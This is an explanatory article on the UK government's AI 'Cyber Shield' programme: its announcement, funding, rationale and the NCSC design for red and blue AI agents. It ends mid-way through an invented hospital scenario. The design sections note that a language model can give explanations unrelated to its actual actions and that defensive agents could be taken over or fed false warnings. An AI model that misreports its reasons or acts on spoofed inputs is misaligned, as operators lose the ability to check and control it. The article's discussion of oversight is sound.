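# The UK's national "cyber shield": Dan Jarvis's April 2026 call for AI cyber defence, and what came of it

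## What Jarvis announced in Glasgow

Cyber Shield is a UK government programme to defend the country's most important computer networks with artificial intelligence (AI). It is meant to find and deal with weaknesses faster than human security teams can. Its first public step came on 22 April 2026, when the Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, asked the companies that build the most advanced AI models to help the government create such defences. In the same speech he announced a voluntary security pledge for businesses and £90 million for cyber resilience, meaning organisations' ability to withstand and recover from attacks.

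Jarvis spoke at CYBERUK, the government's annual conference on cyber security, which ran from 21 to 23 April at the SEC in Glasgow. According to ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* (2026), the audience came from industry, academia and government, and the year's theme was "The next decade: accelerating our cyber defence". Two official texts record what he announced: the speech itself, Jarvis's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, and a Cabinet Office press release, *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government* (2026). They differ in a few places.

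### Who does what

Jarvis, a former army officer, was a minister in two departments. He had been at the Home Office since July 2024 and also at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, since September 2025, according to the government's biography page, *The Rt Hon Dan Jarvis MBE MP*. His Cabinet Office duties, listed on the official page *Minister of State*, included cyber security, resilience and the security of government, but he did not run the agency that would have to build an AI defence.

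That agency is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security. It publishes guidance, runs free protective services and helps organisations through serious attacks. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which gathers intelligence from communications and data and designs the encryption that protects state secrets. This link to GCHQ is why Jarvis could offer the AI companies, among other things, the government's "sovereign classified intelligence" about who is attacking Britain and how.

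The AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, studies and tests advanced AI models, including what an attacker could do with them. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. The OECD policy database entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes it as the national body for research on the safety and security of advanced AI.

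In April 2026 AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak had created in 2023 (Dunlop, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*). DSIT also made policy on the cyber security of the wider economy. Its Secretary of State, Liz Kendall, had signed an open letter to business leaders with Jarvis the week before the conference, and its Cyber Security Minister was Baroness Lloyd (Rowe, *Minister’s cyber speech*). Andy Burnham was appointed Prime Minister on 20 July (Green, 2026, *Live updates as Prime Minister Andy Burnham appoints his Cabinet*) and broke up DSIT within days.

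### How a flaw becomes an attack, or a repair

Suppose a water company uses remote-access software so that its engineers can check the pumps from home. A programming mistake in the software lets a login request written in a certain odd way get past the password check. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its settings that an attacker can use. It is also a zero-day as long as the software's maker does not know about it and so has no fix to offer. The name means that the maker has had zero days to repair it.

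If a friendly researcher finds the flaw, they tell the maker, who writes a patch (a software update that removes the flaw). The water company then installs the patch when it can safely restart the system, perhaps some weeks later. A criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service would keep quiet and use the flaw to break into the system.

Even a patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software, work out what changed, and attack anyone who has not yet updated. David Shepherd of the security firm Ivanti said, in a reaction to the speech collected by Rowe, that criminals with AI can now do this in under 72 hours. Ivanti sells tools for managing updates, so it has an interest in the figure, but the method itself is real.

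An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. An agent set to check the water company's network might read through the code, try strange login requests until one worked, and report what it had found. It might also write a patch, or switch off remote access until the maker supplied one. Jarvis wanted capabilities for "autonomously identifying and addressing vulnerabilities", which covers repairing flaws as well as finding them. Repair is riskier, because a wrong change to a live system could stop the pumps, while a false alarm would waste an hour or so of an engineer's time.

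### The call, the Pledge and the money

The call to the AI companies made the headlines, but it was the least settled of the three announcements. Jarvis addressed it to the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. He said the security tools these firms already sold were valuable for most of the economy. But he said critical national infrastructure, the systems that support essential services such as energy, water and health, needed something the state could not get "simply by purchasing off-the-shelf vendor solutions". He therefore asked the labs to work directly with the government and "co-develop AI for national cyber defence". The government would contribute its intelligence on threats, and industry its speed and engineering talent. The immediate prompt for the call was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that Jarvis told the conference had found thousands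 of zero-days in testing.

Jarvis named no partner for the project and gave no budget or deadline. He also did not say whether the labs would be paid contractors, lend their staff, or hand over models for GCHQ to run on its own machines, which would be very different commitments for a company. The government was "laying the groundwork", and a "formal agenda" would follow "in due course". It was not quite clear whom he was inviting. The speech was aimed at "the frontier AI companies", while in the press release Jarvis appealed to "leading AI companies and UK innovators", which leaves more room for British firms.

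The government told Parliament little more that month. On the day of the speech, an MP asked DSIT whether it had begun discussions with the AI companies attending the conference. Kanishka Narayan, a junior DSIT minister, replied a week later. In his answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026), he described working with frontier AI companies as an "ambition" that the government had set out at CYBERUK.

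The Cyber Resilience Pledge was further along. Organisations that sign it publicly promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, to join Early Warning (a free NCSC service that warns organisations of possible threats to their networks), and to require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate that five basic technical controls are in place. Ministers had settled those terms by April, and Baroness Lloyd had written to the chief executives and chairs of more than 180 large businesses. The formal launch was planned for "this summer" according to the speech and "later this year" according to the press release.

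The £90 million was the firmest of the announcements and probably the easiest to misread, since it was not a budget for AI defence. The government planned to spend it over three years, an average of about £30 million a year, through schemes that DSIT and the NCSC already ran. The press release first allots the whole sum to small and medium-sized businesses, but later describes it as funding for cyber resilience generally, "including amongst" such businesses. In his speech, Jarvis also mentioned "priority areas" and help with Cyber Essentials. Neither text names the schemes or divides the money between them, so it is hard to tell how much any one kind of organisation stood to gain.

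Money for Cyber Shield came only with the October budget. *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports £60 million for a first phase and £70 million for a centre at the NCSC that will use AI to search for vulnerabilities. *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* (Galbraith, 2026) gives a figure of £130 million for Cyber Shield and a programme called NERV, which matches the sum of those two amounts. These figures are separate from April's £90 million.

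Jarvis also promised that the National Cyber Action Plan, on which the government had consulted more than 500 businesses and other organisations, would appear "this summer" and set out all of this in detail. The Plan had already been postponed. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, reported in *Government reinforces its message that there’s no excuse for failing to address* (2026) that it had been expected at CYBERUK itself, and Martin writes that it was first due at the end of 2025, as a "strategy". The government published a separate *Government Cyber Action Plan*, on the security of public services, in January 2026.

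### Where the name came from

Jarvis said the country needed "national scale, AI powered cyber defence capabilities". The word "shield" does not appear in the speech or the press release. On the same day, Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* reported on a national capability "which has been dubbed the 'national cyber shield'", without saying who gave it that name. An official may have used the phrase in a briefing, or a journalist may have coined it. Jarvis kept to similar wording in the Commons the next day, speaking of "national-scale AI cyber-defence", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *National Security* (2026).

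GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, did not use the phrase either. In a lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May, she disclosed that the agency had developed "the blueprint for a new national cyber defence capability" built on AI agents over the past few months. The full text, in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026), does not contain the word "shield". But by then the press had adopted the name and was starting to credit it to the minister. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*, published the day after the lecture, says Jarvis "first announced plans for a 'national cyber shield' in April". The lecture does not give the headline's five-year estimate either, and the magazine gave no source for it.

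The earliest official use of the name "Cyber Shield" on record dates from 7 July, when the NCSC published its design for the project. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, and a colleague identified only as "Harry G." wrote the design and appealed for partners in industry and academia, as The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops* reported. The officials seem to have adopted a name the press was already using, unless one of them had originally supplied it.

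Sources also disagree about when the project first became public. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* dates it to the GCHQ lecture in May, while Computer Weekly dates it to Jarvis in April. Both dates are defensible, since Jarvis asked for partners before the public knew that a design existed. Keast-Butler's reference to the "past few months" makes it very likely that GCHQ was already working on the blueprint when Jarvis spoke, and "laying the groundwork" may have meant only that.

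The idea also seems to have widened when the name changed. Jarvis had talked about vulnerabilities, but in its Annual Review in November the NCSC defined Cyber Shield as a programme "to build agentic detection, analysis and response", in the words of the NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026). Detection and response cover attackers who have already broken in, as well as flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

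### April to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Jarvis calls on frontier labs to help build national AI defences, and announces the Pledge and £90 million | Jarvis |
| 27 May | Keast-Butler discloses that GCHQ has a blueprint | ThePrint |
| 11 June | Jarvis leaves the security post to become Defence Secretary | *The Rt Hon Dan Jarvis MBE MP* |
| 7 July | The NCSC publishes the Cyber Shield design | Infosecurity Magazine |
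| July | The government postpones the National Cyber Action Plan amid the resignation of the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer | Martin |
| 20 July | Andy Burnham becomes Prime Minister | Green |
| 21 July | Jarvis returns as Security Minister | *The Rt Hon Dan Jarvis MBE MP* |
| October | The budget gives £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield | Martin |
| 26 November | The Action Plan is still unpublished; officials are aiming for 9 December | Martin |

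The Pledge also came out on 7 July, and SecurityWeek treated the two announcements as a pair. Jarvis was then at the Ministry of Defence, and Dame Angela Eagle held his old Cabinet Office post for part of the summer. Jarvis has since returned to much the same job he had in April, as a joint Home Office and Cabinet Office minister whose responsibilities again include cyber security.

The departments around him have changed more. The reorganisation that the government set out on 22 July in *Machinery of Government changes* moved AISI and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, science to a renamed business department, and cyber policy to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Record pointed out that this separated cyber policy from AI security work for the first time. Dunlop, writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up of DSIT a mistake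 that would make coordination across government much harder.

She objected to the handling of AI and digital policy in general. Her objection may apply less to Cyber Shield than to most programmes, because the NCSC designed it and the government announced no change to the NCSC or GCHQ. It applies more to the Pledge and DSIT's share of the £90 million, because DSIT, which was responsible for both, no longer exists. They presumably now fall to the culture department with the rest of cyber policy. Jarvis had said the Action Plan would contain the details of all this, but in late November it still had no official publication date. A government spokesperson told Martin only that ministers remained committed to publishing it.

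## The government's case for a national AI defence

With the Action Plan still unpublished, the fullest account of why the government wants an AI defence comes from four speeches. Jarvis and Richard Horne, the chief executive of the NCSC, both spoke in Glasgow on 22 April. Keast-Butler gave her lecture on 27 May, and Horne spoke again on 17 June at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. None of them set out a formal argument, but together they said roughly this:

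1. Attacks now move faster than human teams can respond.
2. The security of British businesses is a matter of national security.
3. Commercial tools alone will not protect critical national infrastructure.
4. The state holds classified intelligence and the frontier labs hold engineering talent, so neither can build the defence alone.

If all that is true, the government and the labs should build a national defence together, as Jarvis asked. The argument also depends on AI being able to help defenders enough to make the project worthwhile. The speakers mostly took this for granted, but the NCSC and AISI argued for it in a joint blog post.

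### Speed

"We cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy," Jarvis told the conference. He said AI was already automating attacks and finding flaws in critical systems faster than people could patch them. His example was Claude Mythos, which had found critical flaws that experts and automated tools had missed for over two decades. AISI, which had also tested Mythos, cautioned that its test networks were easier to break into than real ones, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026).

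Suppose the maker of the water company's faulty remote-access software announces the flaw and publishes a patch on a Monday. According to a 2025 NCSC assessment quoted in Assured (2025), the time between disclosure and exploitation "has shrunk to days", so criminals might be trying the flaw by Thursday. If the company cannot restart its control systems until a planned shutdown three weeks later, the pumps will be exposed for most of that time, even if its engineers work every night. An AI defence might shut off remote access within minutes of the announcement and leave the patch for the shutdown.

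The gap is already shrinking and AI can already find flaws in bulk, but most of the rest of the government's case is forecast. The same NCSC assessment predicted that AI would make intrusions more numerous and more damaging up to 2027, mainly by improving techniques that attackers already used. It expected only the most capable states to benefit fully from AI in advanced operations in the near term, while other groups made do with commercial and open-source models.

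In June Horne added a prediction for 2028 that attackers would use AI to exploit known weaknesses in ageing technology across critical infrastructure. The NCSC judged this "highly likely" according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026), but only "likely" according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026). British intelligence analysts use these terms on a fixed scale, where "highly likely" means a chance of roughly 80 to 90% and "likely" means roughly 55 to 75%.

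The predicted surge in attacks had not arrived by the autumn. In July the NCSC said it had not yet detected attacks by fully autonomous AI systems, though it feared they could "overwhelm traditional defences", Expert Insights reported in *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*. In November Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. By then software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation, Martin noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

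Horne was also more careful than Jarvis about what had changed. He said the danger came from flaws that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" and that attackers could now find and use in far greater numbers. In his view, AI had not created new ways to attack. His account supports the premise about speed but also means that some of the exposure comes from long-standing neglect.

The official tone has since become more urgent. On 1 December Peter Haigh, who co-wrote the Cyber Shield design, published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

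### Jaguar Land Rover and the security of business

Jarvis's second premise was that hostile states would rather "quietly hollow us out" than confront Britain directly. They could do this by hacking the systems that move goods around the country, or the businesses that keep high streets going. His main example was the 2025 cyber attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. He said the physical equivalent would have been hundreds of masked criminals turning up at dealerships, smashing the computers and driving the cars away. He saw "no significant difference" between the two kinds of crime.

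The attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for about five weeks from 1 September 2025. The usual estimate of its cost, £1.9 billion, comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a British non-profit that analyses and grades cyber incidents. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* gives the modelled range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and reports that the CMC considered the attack the most financially damaging cyber event to hit the UK.

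The CMC's estimates cover lost business, incident response, the rebuilding of computer systems and suppliers' losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. The total excludes any ransom and could rise if the attack turned out to have damaged factory control systems, ITPro noted. The attack also affected around 5,000 other organisations. The CMC expected more than half the cost to fall on Jaguar Land Rover itself, City AM reported in *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain’s most expensive cyber attack*.

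The CMC's figure is a modelled estimate, produced before the factories were back to normal. It is much higher than the estimate analysts gave during the shutdown of about £50 million a week, which would come to about £250 million over five weeks. The two figures probably measure different things, since the CMC also counted losses at suppliers and other affected firms. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the company's suppliers. Jarvis's image of ransacked dealerships may understate the attack, because much of the harm came from halted production.

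The attack on Jaguar Land Rover is a strong example of how a crime against one company can become a national problem, but it is weaker evidence for Cyber Shield. Computer Weekly linked the attack to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose collective of criminal hackers, so it does not illustrate the threat from hostile states. Jarvis did not claim that the attackers had used AI. The AI defence he proposed was for the country's "most critical networks", and the government does not class car making as critical national infrastructure. Under the proposals as they stood in April, Jaguar Land Rover would have been a natural candidate for the Pledge but might not have been protected by the shield.

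In Glasgow, Horne said that most of the nationally significant incidents his teams handled now came "directly or indirectly" from other countries' governments, although Tabahriti (2026) reports that he still called criminal threats such as ransomware the most common risk to organisations. He described China as "a peer competitor in cyberspace". At RUSI, he said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem" between June 2025 and May 2026, and that it believed about 75% of them were linked to state actors, according to Professional Security (2026).

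That would be at least 150 incidents in a year, though the "supporting ecosystem" includes organisations around the infrastructure as well as its operators. The NCSC did not describe the incidents, so outsiders have to trust its attribution. But the agency is better placed than anyone else in Britain to know, and the kind of intrusion Horne described has been seen elsewhere. He accused adversaries of "prepositioning", which means quietly breaking into a system and keeping access to it so they can cause disruption if a conflict begins. His clearest example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked campaign against American infrastructure.

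Horne concluded from this that organisations should see cyber security as a "contest". For a decade the NCSC had taught them to manage it as a risk. A company managing a risk can decide how much of it to accept, and can reasonably spend about as much as its competitors. But in a contest, he said, "the only benchmark that matters" is how an organisation's capability compares with its opponent's. He accepted that some breaches were inevitable but thought catastrophes could be avoided, and gave payment cards as an example of security that had held up over time.

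This is probably the best argument for involving the state, though Horne did not take it that far. A regional water company facing the intelligence service of a large country could not afford to match it, and urging the company to try harder would not change that.

The costs and incidents are matters of fact, if the CMC and the NCSC have reported them correctly, but calling business security "national security" is a judgement about who should deal with them. Jarvis applied the label only up to a point, since he also said that no government could "substitute for the decisions" that each organisation had to make.

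### Why not just buy it?

Jarvis gave almost no reasons for the third premise beyond saying that critical infrastructure "requires a fundamentally different approach". Other people have offered reasons for it.

A guest commentary published by RUSI predicts that most organisations will simply use the frontier labs' tools in the short term, except those that handle classified or extremely sensitive code. It argues that Britain will eventually have to work out how to use the best tools for government, defence and critical infrastructure without depending on the firms that supply them.

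Another argument for a national defence is scale, because a product that one water company buys will monitor only that company's network. An intruder who wants to cause mass disruption in wartime will test many companies, and a defence that covered all of them could detect at the second company what it had detected at the first. The NCSC had something like this in mind when it described Cyber Shield as a "national-scale, collaborative approach".

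Neither worry rules out buying commercial software and adapting it. There are many ordinary arrangements between an off-the-shelf licence and joint development, such as a contract for a customised version that runs on the government's own machines. Keast-Butler said in her lecture, published in ThePrint, that sovereignty "doesn't have to mean 'made in the UK'" as long as the country managed its supply chains, dependencies and data carefully. The third premise is therefore a judgement about how much control the state needs. It also depends partly on the factual question of how well commercial tools perform on infrastructure networks, but Jarvis offered no evidence on that.

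The fourth premise is easier to accept. Keast-Butler gave her lecture where wartime codebreakers had used Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, and said the days of such state-owned supercomputers were "long gone". Private companies now build the best AI models, and the British government has no comparable models of its own. She said Britain and its allies had a "narrowing window" to stay ahead in technology and data, and that GCHQ already had "new partnerships with frontier AI labs", but she did not name the labs.

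In return, the government can offer knowledge of the attackers. Earlier in April, the NCSC had warned that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, was taking over home and small-office routers and sending their traffic through its own servers. A defensive agent could use that information to check a network for signs of the same activity. That warning was public, so anyone could use it. The case for working inside government depends on what GCHQ knows but cannot publish without revealing to the attackers how it found out.

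Jarvis said industry could not replicate this, which is true of intercepted communications. He may have exaggerated the gap, since large security firms collect a lot of information about attacks from their customers' machines. Still, each side has something the other lacks. Whether they should therefore develop the defence jointly is a matter of judgement, since the government could instead brief the companies' cleared staff on the threats and then buy what they made.

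### The defender's advantage

The case for an AI defence also depends on AI being useful to defenders, not only to attackers. In a joint post, which AISI introduced in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the NCSC and AISI argue that defenders start with a structural advantage and that AI can help them keep it. They write that defenders can "shape the battlefield", as quoted in LLM Wiki's notes, *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*.

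An attacker who gets into a water company's network has to find out where everything is, which the company should already know. The company can install software that records who logs in and which machines connect to each other, and use those records to learn what normal activity looks like. It can change the network's layout, or add a decoy machine that no employee has any reason to use. It can also openly tell other companies what it has seen, which attackers cannot do to the same extent without giving themselves away.

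The common saying among security people that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once fairly describes the break-in. Once the intruder is inside, the odds favour the defender, because every further step may set off an alarm and the defender needs to notice only one.

The post proposes three uses of AI:

- **Hardening systems before an attack.** AI tools can scan continuously for flaws and bad settings, check which ones an attacker could really use, and trace how several small weaknesses might combine into a way in. In early demonstrations they have also written and applied patches. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June that government teams were finding flaws that would previously have taken "weeks or months to find", as Expert Insights reported in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead*.
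- **Detecting and investigating threats.** Language models can sort through alerts, connect events recorded in different logs and write summaries for human analysts. Later they might remember what they saw months ago, set up decoys and start investigations of their own. This is the use that best fits Horne's worry about prepositioning, since a patient intruder may never do enough in one day to trigger an alarm. The risk is that analysts come to rely on verdicts whose reasoning they cannot see.
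- **Responding.** An AI system could block traffic, isolate a suspicious program or cancel a user's access, in some cases without asking anyone. This shortens the time an intruder has to do damage. It is also the most dangerous of the three uses, because a mistaken response can do more harm than the attack would have done.

The advantage shrinks if attackers adopt AI more effectively than defenders do, or if the defenders' own AI tools are insecure and give intruders another way in. It also depends on ordinary good practice, because AI "won't compensate for weak security foundations", according to the post. A detection system has nothing to analyse if a company keeps no logs, and a company that has lost track of its machines does not know what it has to defend.

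Defenders control their own networks, but people who know the NCSC well differ over the forecast that this control will outweigh what AI gives attackers. In the extract that ADS published, Horne saw only "an opportunity" in April for AI to be "a net positive for cyber defence". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the agency, told Computer Weekly that he was optimistic, pointing out that both sides scan for vulnerabilities and that "goodies do it so they can patch".

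Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, was more pessimistic in September. He argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could, and that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep up, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. If Chismon is right, there is still a case for Cyber Shield, since a country that defended itself without AI would presumably fare worse. But the programme would then only limit losses, which is much less than Jarvis described in Glasgow.

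## How the Cyber Shield is meant to work

Haigh and "Harry G.", whom The Stack described as a capability director at the NCSC, published the Cyber Shield design in a blog post on 7 July. They aimed to use frontier AI to "identify, reduce and resolve our national cyber risk" (quoted in SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge*, 2026). They proposed AI agents to test and defend important networks, and listed six functions a national system of these agents would need.

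This was closer to a list of requirements than an engineering plan. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, some functions, such as automated scanning, are already partly in use, but nobody has yet built a system that repairs vulnerabilities entirely by itself.

### Red agents and blue agents

An organisation can rehearse for an attack by splitting its security staff into a red team, which tries to break in, and a blue team, which tries to stop them. Cyber Shield would give both jobs to AI agents. According to teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence*, red agents would help with penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Blue agents would defend the same systems in real time.

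The red and blue agents can use each other's results. If a red agent at the water company found a way past the password check in the remote-access software, the blue agent could fix the flaw, and the red agent could then attack again to test the repair. Human teams do this too, but many organisations pay for a penetration test only once a year or so, and a weakness that appears the week after may remain until the next test. Agents could repeat the test every time somebody changed the system.

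The NCSC expects to build the shield in stages. Agents would first find vulnerabilities and threats, and automated repair would follow, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. Sharing insights and containing breaches would come later. The agents themselves would also have to be secure, because a blue agent with permission to change a hospital's settings would be a valuable target for an intruder to take over.

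### Who controls the agents

Each organisation would control the agents on its own network. A hospital trust, the NHS body that runs one or more hospitals, might let its blue agent cancel a stolen password but not disconnect a scanner. Government bodies and regulators could also set limits, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026). A regulator might, for example, forbid every agent in the electricity industry from operating a power station's controls. It is unclear whose limits would apply if they conflicted.

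Press accounts differ on whether the state could also direct the agents. The Stack quoted the NCSC as wanting agents to "run national-level operations on behalf of the country". Infosecurity Magazine and ITPro wrote that the agents would run such operations under the control of individual organisations. Computer Weekly gave both versions, joined by "or".

Who commands the agents would matter a great deal in an emergency. If the NCSC believed an attack was about to spread through the health service, it might want every trust to close the same network connection at once. It could order this if it commanded the agents. If the trusts were in command, the NCSC could only send a request, which each agent would handle under the rules its owner had set.

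The trusts would probably be in charge. FutureScot's *UK Government to harness agentic AI for new national ‘cyber shield’* describes separately controlled agents cooperating to carry out the national operations, which reconciles most of the accounts. But the word "or" leaves open the possibility that the state would run some agents itself, perhaps on government networks.

It is also unclear what the NCSC would provide. The Stack wrote of a "national fleet" of agents, which suggests that the government would build and deploy them. teiss described a common framework of approved tools and processes that organisations could adopt, which suggests a standard for products made by others. The title of the Cyber Shield page in the NCSC's Annual Review, "Building the UK's agentic cyber defence ecosystem", fits teiss's description better.

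### Reliable and explainable AI

Before a blue agent changes a live system, the system's owner needs good reason to think the change is safe. The agent would take in the evidence of a threat, the state of the system and the limits set by its owner. It would then make or propose a change and give reasons that a person could check.

The NCSC wants AI that owners can authorise to make "safe, reliable, and significant real-time changes", in ITPro's wording. Significant changes are the hard part because a mistake can affect many people. For decades, antivirus software has quarantined suspicious files without asking, but when it makes a mistake, usually one person loses one file. If an agent wrongly disconnects a hospital server, a whole ward may lose its computers.

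Scale makes this harder. If 1,000 organisations each had an agent that made ten changes a day and was right 99% of the time, about 100 changes a day would be wrong. Most might be harmless, but engineers would have to find the ones that were not, and some of those would be in hospitals or power companies.

Explanations help with this only if they give the actual reasons for the action. A language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with what it did, so an engineer would also want to see the evidence, such as the login records that triggered the response. Press accounts of the design do not say what error rate the NCSC would accept or how it would measure it.

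### Federated agents

Federated agents belong to separate organisations but can exchange information and act together. An agent at one hospital trust might warn an agent at another of an attack, or ask it to block something. The receiving agent would have to establish who sent the message, judge how far to rely on it and check the request against its own organisation's rules. It could then act, refer the matter to a person or reject the request.

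According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC says this will need "trust infrastructure". Part of that is proving identity, which websites already do with digital certificates. A recognised body issues the certificate, and the visitor's browser checks it. Agents could use certificates in the same way.

A certificate would show that a warning came from the first trust's agent, but not that it was true. The agent might have made a mistake, or an intruder might have fed it false data. A single false alarm could make every hospital that believed it disconnect itself. The agents could wait until several unrelated organisations had reported the same thing, but waiting would use up some of the time the system is supposed to save.

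Organisations already exchange warnings through their staff, and some security products read lists of dangerous addresses automatically. Agents that negotiate and act across organisations are a much larger step. According to The Record, the NCSC acknowledged that some of the six functions "will need significant progress in research". The use of agents across organisations is probably one of them.

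### Vulnerability discovery and mitigation

A red agent would start with whatever the owner could give it, such as a program's code and settings and a map of the network. It would look for weaknesses and try to exploit them, ideally on a test copy, to show that they were real. A blue agent would then work out a response to each successful attack.

That response might be remediation, which removes the flaw or its effect, or only mitigation, which makes the flaw harder to exploit or limits the damage. Closing the water company's remote-access page to the outside internet would be mitigation, because the programming mistake would still be there. Most organisations run software that others wrote, and only the maker can properly patch a closed commercial product. A hospital's blue agent could therefore often only contain the problem until the maker released a patch.

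AI is much further along with finding flaws than with fixing them. *When AI leaves the lab* describes a government pilot in which the flaws AI found still had to go through the ordinary patching process, with human review. The NCSC advises organisations to work on the difficulties of automating mitigation, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*.

This imbalance could make things worse for a while. The NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", in which new vulnerabilities come to light faster than most organisations can fix them, according to The Record. Red agents at hundreds of organisations would add to it. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked in Computer Weekly whether a large-scale scanner's findings would be dealt with or "simply disappear into the abyss". A hospital that already has more known flaws than its staff can patch would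 gain little from a system that finds more, unless the system also helped staff choose which to patch first.

### Coordinated detection and response

A blue agent would look for intruders by checking its owner's records of logins and network connections, along with findings from agents at other organisations. If it found signs of a break-in, it could isolate a machine or cancel an account. It would then tell the other organisations what to look for, such as the address of a server the attacker had used or the name of a file left behind.

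The NCSC's Early Warning service already does a simpler version of this. Cyber Shield would let organisations' agents warn each other directly in real time.

The obstacles to sharing intelligence are partly legal and commercial. A hospital's records may contain information about patients and staff, and a company may not want its competitors or its regulator to know that someone has broken in. Pete Luban of the security firm AttackIQ told Infosecurity Magazine that the biggest challenge would be getting government, infrastructure operators and private companies to share intelligence in a way that was "trusted and actionable".

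Agents might make this easier by sharing the clue without the records. A hospital could tell others which address to search for without sending them any patient's details. But the recipients would then have less evidence to judge whether the warning was right.

### National-level scanning

Every machine reachable over the internet has a numerical IP address, and organisations often hold ranges of these addresses. A scanner sends a harmless request to each address in a range and examines the reply, which may reveal what software the machine runs and how old it is. According to The Stack, the NCSC wants to do this automatically for "critical UK IP ranges" and analyse the combined results. FutureScot adds that the scans would cover web domains, the names people use to find websites.

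The result for a single hospital would be a list of its exposed machines. Results from across the country would help the NCSC estimate how many critical organisations had the same weakness and decide which to call first. They would also be very useful to an attacker, so the NCSC would have to guard them well.

British officials have scanned parts of the internet for years. By 2018 the NCSC was offering public-sector bodies a free service called Web Check, which looked for problems such as out-of-date certificates and sent the owner a plain-English report on how to fix them, according to Civil Service Quarterly's *Active cyber defence for the UK* (2018). Like most scanners, Web Check left the repairs to the owner.

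Private companies such as Shodan also scan the whole internet and sell the results. The state can add knowledge of which addresses belong to a hospital or a power station, and is better placed to get the owner to heed a warning. But an outside scan shows only the machines that can be reached from the internet. It would miss an old computer inside a hospital's network, which an intruder could reach after breaking in elsewhere. Finding that computer would require an agent inside the network.

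### National-level mitigation

Some protective steps work without changing the threatened machine. If criminals have infected computers at fifty companies and control them through one web domain, internet providers can stop their customers from connecting to that domain. The computers stay infected, but the criminals can no longer use the domain to send them instructions or collect stolen data.

This function would take a list of domains and networks that the NCSC knows to be malicious and block them across the country. The NCSC already does some of this under Active Cyber Defence, its set of automated services. One of them, Share and Defend, has worked with industry partners to block almost a billion attempts to reach malicious sites, according to Security On Screen's *Almost one billion attempts to access malicious sites blocked*. The NCSC has also worked with Netcraft, a private company,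 since June 2016 to remove phishing sites and malicious software from the internet, according to Civil Service Quarterly.

The billion figure counts attempts to connect, and one infected computer can try the same address thousands of times a day, so the figure does not measure how many attacks failed. Criminals can also register a new domain within minutes. Cyber Shield would have to spot the replacement and block it faster than people can, without blocking a legitimate site that a hospital depends on.

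This part of the design continues the NCSC's earlier work most directly, and Haigh described the aim as "the future of active cyber defence". In *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2*, the NCSC noted that most of its services dated from 2017 and that private companies had since improved what they offered. It said it should concentrate on gaps in the market, or on work where being part of GCHQ gave it a special advantage. National blocking easily meets those criteria, but a red agent for a single company might not, since security firms already sell automated testing.

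### An illustration: one flaw at a hospital trust

This invented example shows how the six functions would fit together. Suppose 900 British organisations, including hospital trusts, councils and water companies, use the same file-transfer program. A mistake in its login page lets an outsider run commands on the server. Neither the program's maker nor anyone in Britain knows about the mistake.

The NCSC has not published a full list of the steps it can already automate, so some labels here are inferences from the July design and existing services.

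1. **A red agent at one trust finds the flaw.** Working on a test copy of the server, it sends malformed login requests until one of them makes the program run a command. It records exactly how it did this. *People can automate this step today, though staff still choose what to test and check the findings.*
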